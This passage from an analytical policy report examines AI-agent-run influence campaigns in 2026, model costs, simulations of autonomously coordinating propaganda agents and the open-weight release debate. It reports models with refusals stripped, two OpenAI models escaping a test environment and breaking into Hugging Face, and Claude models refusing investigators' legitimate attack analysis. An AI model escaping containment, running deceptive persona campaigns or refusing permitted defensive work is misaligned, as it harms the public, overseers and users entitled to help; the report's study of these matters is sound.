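With these assumptions, DeepSeek is cheaper only when more than about 92% of the tokens it reads are cached. Models also differ in how many tokens they need to finish the same job. When CAISI compared costs on tasks that both models had solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

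Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini favours the American side, because GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that came close enough to V4 Pro in ability without costing significantly more per token. An operator would probably have paid more for a leading closed model, but wouldn't need one to write short comments.

Self-hosting replaces the charge per token with the cost of a machine. CAISI ran V4 Pro on data-centre chips that few people have at home. Assuming a suitable machine rents for $25 an hour, it costs $600 a day, even when the agents are idle. That is about ten times DeepSeek's API price for the simple comments. For a billion uncached tokens a day, renting is cheaper than either API, but only if one machine can handle an average of about 11,600 tokens a second.

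Cost could therefore matter to a small firm that runs a thousand browser agents all day, since $1,775 a day is more than $53,000 a month. It would hardly have mattered for the 35 accounts in the Iranian network that Meta removed. Even at 50,000 tokens per comment with no caching, 20 comments a day from each account would have cost a total of about $62 a day with V4 Pro and $29 with GPT-5.4 mini.

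### Licences and languages

Licence terms are unlikely to have determined which models operators chose. Some developers put almost no conditions on their models, while others forbid certain uses. Tencent, for example, prohibits uses of its Hunyuan model that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*. But an operator running fake accounts is already breaking social networks' rules, and a developer can't enforce its licence against someone it can't identify.

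A registered company like IntelEye has a little more to fear from a lawsuit, so a permissive licence might reassure it. Permissive licences also let other people publish modified versions of a model, including versions with refusals removed, which operators can download ready-made.

Language could have mattered more, because IntelEye's agents joined an Israeli debate and the Iranian agents had to sound American. On CAISI's multilingual knowledge test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83%, DeepSeek V3.1 82%, gpt-oss 78% and GPT-5 88%. The Chinese models did slightly better than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, but worse than GPT-5, the leading closed one. The test doesn't include Hebrew, and a model can answer factual questions in a language without sounding like a native speaker.

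### CopyCop chose an American model

The Russian network CopyCop's use of a self-hosted Llama 3 is the best evidence that operators care more about open weights than about a model's origin. Its organisers are close to a government hostile to the United States, yet they very likely chose an American model. Recorded Future identifies two likely candidates, both versions of Llama that other people had already modified to remove refusals and published.

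At the Moscow round table in January 2025, CopyCop's John Mark Dougan complained that there were no very good models to "amplify Russian news" and that existing ones had a Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for access to its articles so that he could train Western models on the Russian government's point of view. To do that, he would have needed a model whose weights he could change, and Llama's were available.

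The timing weakens the comparison with 2026. The US Treasury described the server in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1 and about eight months before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads. Llama was an obvious choice at the time. If Dougan had started in 2026, he might well have picked Qwen or DeepSeek for the same reason he picked Llama.

Operators also mix models from different countries. According to Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), influence networks linked to China and Russia have used both foreign and domestic AI tools since at least 2022. The Iranian institutions that used Claude fit this pattern. An organisation might use the best American model it can access to write its strategy and a downloaded model to post, so finding a Chinese model in part of a campaign doesn't mean its operators rejected American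 ones.

### GoLaxy and the Chinese state

For a Chinese state-backed operator, a Chinese model may simply be the normal choice. The leaked papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by state researchers, give the best available view inside such an organisation. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to the 399 pages in 2025. Goldstein studied them with the political scientist Brett Benson, and Vanderbilt has published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

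The papers describe a system that profiles people on social media and addresses them through fake personas. GoLaxy claimed to have worked on public opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan and compiled profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The company denied to the Times that it had built a bot network or done any work related to Hong Kong. The newspaper found it unclear whether the system worked as well as GoLaxy claimed.

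Accounts of DeepSeek's role vary. The Record says DeepSeek animated the personas, and Thomson quotes Goldstein as saying some of the documents refer to it. But The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), citing GoLaxy's website, reports its use only on the company's public-facing platform. Goldstein and Benson make the same connection in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025) and identify the model as DeepSeek-R1.

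GoLaxy very probably used DeepSeek in a product that it advertised openly, but the evidence that DeepSeek wrote posts for GoLaxy's fake personas is much weaker. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed. The New York Times couldn't establish from the documents whether the system had automatically produced propaganda at all.

Still, GoLaxy's circumstances suggest why a Chinese operator might use a Chinese model without thinking much about American monitoring. One of its investors is Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company, and the public platform worked with Sugon's machines and DeepSeek. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a wider market of for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad. A firm that sells to Chinese security agencies would have trouble justifying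 putting the agencies' plans on a server in California. The Chinese army has apparently made a similar choice, since Recorded Future (2025) judges that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025.

The models' political training could also suit a Chinese operator. In tests NIST reported, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The effect depends on the language, though. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so its training would help less with comments for Americans. An operator can also just tell the model which opinion to express.

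An Iranian operator would gain from having its own copy of a model, because neither an American ban nor a Chinese decision to cut off access could take it away. The operator has no reason to trust Chinese companies with its plans, and it gets no benefit from a model's views on Taiwan.

For an Israeli firm, publicity may be the greater risk. Anthropic publicly named a French advertising agency after connecting it to a network of fake news sites, and a company that depends on contracts could lose clients if it were named. It would have good reason to keep its prompts away from companies that publish such findings, although a newspaper still reported on IntelEye.

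## How much did the models add to what the operators could do?

The 2026 campaigns give good evidence that the models let operators write posts for less money, some evidence that they replaced people who would otherwise have run the fake accounts, and almost none that they won over more readers than human writers would have. Officials called the campaigns crude, and IntelEye's co-founder said his agents had little success.

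### Writing more for less

If a person needs two minutes to read a post and comment on it, a thousand accounts each posting 20 comments a day would require about 667 hours of work a day, or 83 people on eight-hour shifts. At the spring 2026 price, DeepSeek V4 Pro could write a day's comments for about $59. At the same rate of posting, the 35 accounts in the Iranian network that Meta removed would require three people. The saving in labor is therefore large for an operation of IntelEye's size but small for the Iranian one.

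Operators do use models to produce text in bulk. The Israeli for-hire network mass-produced comments through an API, and one person in rural Bangladesh had Claude write at least 300 false stories. Text that takes less effort to produce doesn't have to be worse. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such tools and concludes that propagandists can expand their output without losing credibility.

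The operators probably didn't need a Chinese model for this. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London gave the same job to four small models: Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini Nano, and Mistral Small from the French company Mistral. Each model answered 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political personas, from far left to far right. It replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind.

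None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models' average scores for staying in character ranged from 3.9 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice of model explained at most about 5% of the variation in how well the replies matched the persona's voice and ideology, while the choice of persona mattered much more. When the models had to argue against another comment, the share of strongly ideological replies from the far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

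A copy of Qwen gave all these scores, and no human checked them. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, since it rated them the least in character. But a model may well miss something unnatural that a native speaker would notice. Olejnik also didn't test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

### Fewer people at the keyboard

According to Frenkel and colleagues, officials and researchers said that agents made the campaigns faster and larger than people could easily achieve. Nobody has published how many people worked on any of the four campaigns, so we can't tell how much labour the agents saved. An operation that uses models can still have a large staff. The Chinese law enforcement operation that OpenAI described had hundreds of people as well as locally run models.

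Simulations give a better idea of which jobs agents could take over. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents can coordinate a campaign by themselves. The team, from the University of Southern California and two other universities, built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

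The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and another agent combined the proposals into a plan. The researchers ran three simulations of each condition, each lasting 50 rounds.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
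|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that boosted other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the campaign's hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Once the simulated operators knew who their teammates were, they boosted each other almost exclusively, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. Planning together added fairly little. For a real operator, this unprompted coordination would mean less work for staff who match messages across accounts. But ordinary users didn't comment more, and the operators' audience didn't become more diverse. Users who posted the campaign's hashtag didn't necessarily agree with the campaign.

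Three runs per condition are too few to be confident about the smaller differences. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents. The coordination also makes the operator's accounts easier to detect, because accounts that keep boosting each other form the kind of cluster that behavioural detection looks for.

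In August 2026, Olejnik and six colleagues automated more of the job in the TechLetters simulation, which ran 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 simulated users on Gemma 4 31B (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *IO Factory*). The researchers set the goal and limits, and the agents chose their own actions, from studying the audience to revising the campaign. According to TechLetters, the system also worked with the Chinese models Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2.

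The team ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with an otherwise identical one without operators. One campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about persuasion. When a simulated user saw a post, a model judged how persuasive it was. A formula multiplied that score by several factors, including the user's trust in the source, a weight for repetition, the model's confidence in its judgment and an update rate that the researchers had chosen in advance. If they had doubled that rate, each post would have moved each user about twice as far, up to the ends of the scale. The experiment shows that agents can run a campaign from start to finish, but Olejnik and colleagues write that their results don't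 estimate real-world persuasion.

Neither simulation had Instagram's sign-up checks or Meta's investigators looking for fake accounts, and the simulated users had no television, friends or jobs. The operators also made up a far larger share of the accounts than they would in reality, at 20% in the USC simulation and 9% in IO Factory, where they reached about half the users. If IntelEye's thousand working accounts had been active among two million Israelis, they would have made up about 0.05% of the accounts.

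### Are AI swarms already here?

The best-known warning about agent-run campaigns appeared in the journal Science in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

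Their main worry is false consensus. People partly judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand fake accounts that look independent could make a fringe view seem popular. Swarms could also harass a politician or journalist out of public life without persuading anybody. The authors present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Three of them also worked on IO Factory, so the simulation isn't independent support for the warning.

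The 2026 campaigns match part of the definition of a swarm. Officials said the agents coordinated messages on several platforms with little supervision. None of the public accounts describes agents learning from people's reactions, which is probably the ability that would most distinguish a swarm from a large botnet.

Data from X suggest that swarms were not yet common there. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. The number of posts from these accounts fell by half over that period. Between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts were active for each country every year, with no major increase. Operators mostly reused old accounts for new campaigns and did not widely use agents to create new ones.

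The operators seem to have used AI for things other than posting more, which suggests that the effort of writing hadn't been limiting how much they posted. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used rose from two to six. The operators' accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. Two Six Technologies thinks operators are trying to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid X's bot detection.

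The warning in Science and the data from X can both be right. The warning is mostly about what swarms could do, while Two Six Technologies counted what certain operators had done on one platform. One of the abilities the warning attributes to swarms is imitating human behaviour, and the accounts on X were already moving in that direction.

The data also leave out most of the campaigns in the Times story. Two Six Technologies didn't look for Iranian or Israeli operations. It excluded disposable accounts that push a single story, and accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning China, Russia or Ukraine. The data would therefore miss a Chinese agent that posed as an Ohio voter and complained only about taxes. Convincing agents are harder to identify, so their number is probably the least certain part of the count.

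Account totals depend heavily on which accounts are counted. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions a network of 200,000 accounts that X removed. This is probably the takedown of Chinese bots that DiResta (2026) discusses in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*. If so, the network had about 18 times as many accounts as the highest yearly count for China. Many of them may have been dormant or disposable, and Two Six Technologies doesn't count those. The finding that account numbers stayed stable therefore applies to persistent accounts, and operators may still have been creating disposable ones in bulk.

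### What do 80,000 followers show?

Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, wrote in October 2026 that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

The Iranian network's following is not enough evidence to answer that question. Some people may follow an account for its memes and scroll past the politics, some may already have disliked the Republican Party, and other followers may be fake.

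Some accounts on X had many followers but got little engagement. In each of the three years, Two Six Technologies found about 15 inauthentic pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers. Their posts received an average of 17 to 22 engagements, such as likes and shares, and some of those came from other fake accounts. For an account with 20,000 followers, 20 engagements is one for every thousand followers. The typical inauthentic account received only one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts.

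To measure whether the posts changed opinions, researchers would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't. Researchers have done this for the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency didn't necessarily fail, because it also wanted to spread distrust. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the 2026 campaigns.

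### Can AI persuade people who didn't ask for it?

In the laboratory, AI is now better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In another test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

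The researchers found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This matters for fake accounts because a two-sentence Instagram comment can't hold much information. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, while most people who see a stranger's comment haven't.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested less direct persuasion in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

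Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The experiment used a chatbot that people had chosen to use, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of fake accounts. But if hidden persuasion by a familiar assistant does so little in two months, comments from an unknown account would probably do even less.

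Private messages could be a bigger risk than public posts. The contacts of the Iranian activist whose Telegram account was cloned thought they were talking to someone they knew, so they were likely to read long replies and answer them. An agent that could keep up many such conversations would have more of the advantages that models have in the laboratory. But reports on the four campaigns describe mostly public posts and comments.

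An operation can also succeed without changing opinions. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Dean Jackson that Russian campaigns often try to change what people talk about. They measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that used influencers to spread invented stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine. One story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could measure how much people talked about the story by counting posts on X that contained both words.

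They did this for 11 stories over a year and a half. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy were about it. This is a far larger effect on public debate than any known result of the four agent-run campaigns. But a word count also includes posts that mock or debunk the story. The campaign Jackson and Hendrix describe also relied on influencers with existing audiences, which agents can't easily supply even though they can invent more such stories.

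### The autumn elections

The elections in Israel and the United States in autumn 2026 were an early test of whether agent-run campaigns would spread. IntelEye's accounts had joined the Israeli debate over the summer, but the best-documented foreign operation in the final weeks was Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates news sites. Its latest wave targeted elections in Israel, the United States and France, according to research by the security company Alethea, summarised in NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026).

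From 7 to 9 October, more than 50 fake accounts on X published coordinated messages. Over a thousand others then spread them in about 150,000 quote posts. They placed these under posts by popular politicians and news outlets and added no text, which helped them avoid keyword searches. The links led to copies of Walla, Le Parisien and Le Point at web addresses the operators had registered 17 months earlier.

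Real users engaged very little, and the fake accounts did most of the sharing. Each of the thousand accounts posted about 150 times in three days, which a simple script can do. NEWSru.co.il doesn't mention AI agents. The accounts were also much more conspicuous than the careful ones in the data from Two Six Technologies, so some operators evidently still rely on volume.

Other operations did reach Israelis through the press. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* reports that nearly one in five identified campaigns planted material that Israeli media presented as real news. The share among all campaigns may be lower, because a campaign that fools a newspaper is more likely to be noticed. The article also describes AI-written Hebrew as flawless and almost free. That may help Iranian operators more than automation does, because they would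 otherwise need fluent Hebrew speakers. But any good multilingual model could provide this gain in quality.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Russia was the most active foreign country online before the US midterms on 3 November, and that China and Iran were also involved. Officials feared that operators would use AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan campaigns against the midterms, but in mid-October it wasn't clear that they were. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reports that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections.

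On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably made with AI and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated some of its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate are already interested and may trust the answer, so spreading claims this way avoids some of the problems of commenting under strangers' posts. Doppelganger may also benefit, since Google had indexed at least 12 of its fake articles, although Alethea found no case of an AI system citing them.

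Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the midterm results had raised tensions within online political communities but hadn't led to disruptive activity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterms. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied.

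The reply rate is useful evidence because it shows how hard it is to start a conversation. The polling argument is weaker. Too many things affect an election for its result to show what a small influence operation achieved. Iran's fake accounts attacked Republicans, so the same reasoning could credit them with the Democrats' four points, which is hard to believe of 35 accounts that Meta had removed by the end of August.

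Agent-run campaigns may also have gone unnoticed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms. Social networks could still find fake accounts on their own, but they had fewer partners to compare findings with. The lack of a confirmed agent-run campaign in the final weeks is therefore only modest evidence that there wasn't one.

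## What does the case add to the argument over releasing model weights?

The campaigns give critics of open release a real example of political misuse, but not a very persuasive one. The operators could probably have done most of the work with hosted models, older open-weight models or a small staff. The example has had little visible effect on policy. Since September, policymakers in Washington have mostly argued about hacking, copied technology and American companies' growing dependence on Chinese models.

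### Who responded to the Times report?

Few public statements cite the report. The clearest responses are Chan and Crichton's comments to the newspaper itself and the articles that retold the story. DeepSeek and the Chinese government don't seem to have answered it. Many people in Washington spoke about Chinese open-weight models that autumn, but most were continuing an earlier argument.

The most detailed statement from Congress is a joint report that Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had opened their investigation in April, five months before the Times story. They examined where the models come from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). None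 of their five findings is about fake accounts. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October as an early warning. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

An influence operation drew a direct response from Congress in June, but it involved a hosted model. IANS's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* (2026) reports that a congressional leader accused China of exploiting America's open political system after OpenAI disclosed that China-linked users had written political content with ChatGPT.

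US agencies were mostly concerned with how Chinese developers build their models. Ten days before the Times story, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation of American companies' models, which means training a model on another model's answers (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

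Defenders of open models also focused on other issues. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), written six days after the Times story, gives hacking and bioweapons as its examples of misuse. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Even DiResta's October article, which is about AI agents and influence operations, opens with Iranian propagandists who used Claude, a closed model.

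The response was probably weak partly because both sides had already made up their minds. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* says Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July sent the Washington debate "into overdrive". Four crude campaigns, with no published technical evidence about the models, were unlikely to change many positions two months later. It is also much easier to show that a bank lost data than that a comment changed somebody's vote.

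### Arguments for and against open release

Few of the people and organisations named in the 2026 debate want a complete ban on publishing weights. Hedlin mentions AI safety experts who expect a ban "before too long", but most proposals would limit where Americans can use Chinese models, or make access to the US market depend on safety tests.

The main argument for restriction is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Hedlin, who wants more American open-weight models, concedes that developers can't recall a model once someone has downloaded it and that users can often remove its guardrails easily. The chairmen at the House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Chan points out that no company can shut down a model on private hardware. Together, these points mean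 that a developer can't undo a mistake after releasing a model.

Control by a company has drawbacks too, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face's investigators first turned to two Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators then switched to a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, and got useful information from it.

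Anthropic could answer that it should give trusted investigators a version with fewer refusals. That would help companies that apply in advance, but a small firm might not think to apply until the day somebody breaks in.

Researchers who study influence operations have the same need. The University of Southern California's simulation and IO Factory both used open-weight models to play propagandists thousands of times. A hosted model might refuse, or its provider might mistake the researchers for real operators and close their account. Published weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat the experiment years later.

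The privacy argument is strongest for people with legitimate secrets, such as a law firm's clients. It applies particularly to Chinese models because DeepSeek's own API sends customers' prompts to a Chinese company. Airbnb said it used a limited number of Chinese open-weight models, and only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. It could do that only because the developers had published the weights.

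Critics of open release could accept all this and still say that most people don't need to run their own model. A hospital can use a hosted model whose provider agrees by contract not to keep the hospital's prompts. But the provider would then give up much of the monitoring that makes hosted models safer, so the critics would have to decide which customers deserve the exception.

Competition is another common reason to favour openness. If only hosted models existed, a handful of companies would set prices and decide who could use the technology. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* argues that open models lower costs and barriers to innovation. Large American technology companies also oppose broad limits on Chinese models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). They have a commercial interest,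 since cheap models reduce their costs.

The House chairmen worry instead about dependence on China. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

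The comparison fits future models better than those a company already has. If Beijing cut off access, an American firm could keep running its copy of GLM-5.2 but wouldn't get the next version. The same is true of an Iranian influence operator. A developer can't publish weights that the firm can keep using but the operator can't.

The case for forbidding a release because it is permanent therefore depends on how much harm the model lets people do that they couldn't do otherwise. Being able to strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars matters much more if people can then use the model to break into banks than if they can use it to write insulting comments about a senator.

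### What would the operators have done without these models?

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what is possible with existing alternatives. Estimating it here requires asking what each operator would have used to pursue the same goal without the Chinese open-weight models.

**Hosted models.** *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* notes that Iranian operators had misused OpenAI's models as early as August 2024. At spring 2026 prices, a small OpenAI model was cheaper for short comments than DeepSeek V4 Pro. With only hosted models, operators would mainly have lost protection from bans and monitoring. *AI propaganda factories*, from TechLetters, argues that hosted models are poorly suited to sustained operations because providers can too easily detect, restrict or shut down operators. The Iranian institutions that planned their campaigns on Claude evidently considered it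 suitable, but Anthropic later banned them.

How much an operator gains by avoiding bans depends on how fast the provider finds its accounts. Suppose an operator needs two days to replace a banned account. If the provider takes 30 days to find each account, the operator is active for 30 of every 32 days, or 94% of the time. If the provider takes three days, the operator is active 60% of the time. Self-hosting would increase the operator's active time by 6 percentage points in the first example and 40 in the second.

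So an open-weight model becomes more useful to operators as OpenAI and Anthropic get better at catching them. This calculation omits the risk of exposure, which a private company might fear more than losing a few days.

**Older open-weight models.** The four small models that Olejnik tested in 2025 didn't refuse to write any of the political replies he asked for, and CopyCop was very likely producing articles with Llama 3 before DeepSeek released R1. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, concludes that adversaries can already build convincing AI-driven bot systems with commercially available technology. The centre tested eight leading models, and their vulnerability scores ranged from 5.75% to 80%. Some were therefore much harder to misuse than others, but an operator needs only one that is easy to misuse.

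The newest Chinese models, then, add very little when the task is writing comments. They probably add more when an agent has to open accounts and plan over several days, because newer models are better at using tools over many steps. We don't know whether the campaigns needed that ability. According to Sellek, IntelEye bought its accounts instead of opening them.

Hiring people to run a thousand accounts would take 667 hours of work a day. Even at an assumed wage of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1,330 a day, compared with $59 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator would also get a large saving from almost any other recent language model, open or closed. A government could pay the wages instead, although employees can quit, talk to reporters or write unconvincing English.

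The four operators would have lost different things. No operator has said what else it considered, so the alternatives in this table are inferences.

| Campaign | Likely alternative | What the operator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | About three people, or hosted models reached through VPNs | Little, if the campaign had only the 35 accounts Meta removed |
| China | A Chinese developer's hosted model, or weights the developer had kept private | Almost nothing |
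| IntelEye | An American hosted model | Secrecy, if it was a real campaign; the chance to study weak safeguards, if it was research |
| Second Israeli company | A hosted model | Perhaps nothing, if it ran the network that already used an API |

The Chinese campaign is the least useful example for critics of open release, because a Chinese state agency could probably get access to a domestic model even if the developer hadn't published it. Publication matters more to outsiders, such as foreign companies or the governments of sanctioned countries.

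But the marginal-risk test can miss the combined effect of many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that can run fake accounts. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because nine others are available, but together the ten let operators avoid every AI company's monitoring. It therefore makes sense to compare a world with open-weight models to one without any. Without them, the Iranian and Israeli operators would have had to hire people or use a hosted model, whose provider might have caught them early.

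No government can undo the release of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, because people already have copies. A new restriction could only keep operators from getting better models, and the existing ones are good enough for writing fake comments.

The argument for restricting model weights is stronger for hacking, where improvements in model capability matter more. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

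### Would limits on American releases help?

Congress could ban Meta or OpenAI from publishing weights, but it has no such power over DeepSeek in China. If officials are right about the models in the Times story, all four operators would still have had the models they used under a ban on American releases.

Hedlin therefore considers such a ban a big mistake and wants the United States to release more open-weight models. He proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to paying American developers for ones that meet set standards of performance and safety. He wants federal agencies to favour secure American open-weight models where they most need customised or self-hosted ones. He also wants American closed-model companies to sell other American labs the right to train on their models' answers.

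The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* similarly proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for American open weights. Critics of Chinese models also want to promote American open weights. One of the House chairmen's 12 recommendations is an American open-weight initiative, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

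Releasing more American open-weight models could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it wouldn't stop fake accounts. CopyCop very likely used Llama when it was the obvious choice, so an Iranian operator would presumably use a better American model if one appeared.

Hedlin hopes that American researchers will develop guardrails that users can't easily remove, and that the United States will share them, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But while Soviet engineers had good reason to want safe reactors, an influence operator has no reason to want guardrails and can choose the model with the weakest ones.

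His argument about diplomacy is more convincing. If both countries publish leading models, a rule about testing them would burden both, and China would have less reason to see it as an attempt to cripple its AI industry. Such an agreement could limit which new models become available, but operators would still have the old ones.

The United States can also try to slow Chinese developers down. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can work only at the right points. Chips are an obvious one, because training a large model takes many of them. The November rule on remote access applies at this point, well before a developer has weights to publish.

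Policy can also target distillation. The Atlantic Council recommends enforcing laws against credential fraud and trade-secret theft instead of prohibiting a broad class of models. AI companies can also make distillation harder. For example, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has restricted users from changing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If they work, such measures may weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but they would not affect agents running on today's models.

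### What can developers do before they publish?

A developer has its best chance to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. It can test the model, release it in stages, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or train it to resist tampering. All four help more against weapons and cyberattacks than against fake accounts.

Just Security proposes testing all AI models before and after deployment, and allowing them into the American market only if they pass. A useful test of an open-weight model has to include a version without its refusals, because an operator can remove them. Testers could run that version on a simulated social network and measure how many accounts it opens and how long they last.

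But the proposal lists cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control as the risks to test for, so a model could pass and still be very good at running accounts that pose as voters. It would also be hard to decide what counts as failing a test for this, because the abilities involved, such as opening an account, staying polite and remembering what it said last week, are useful to any business with a customer-service desk.

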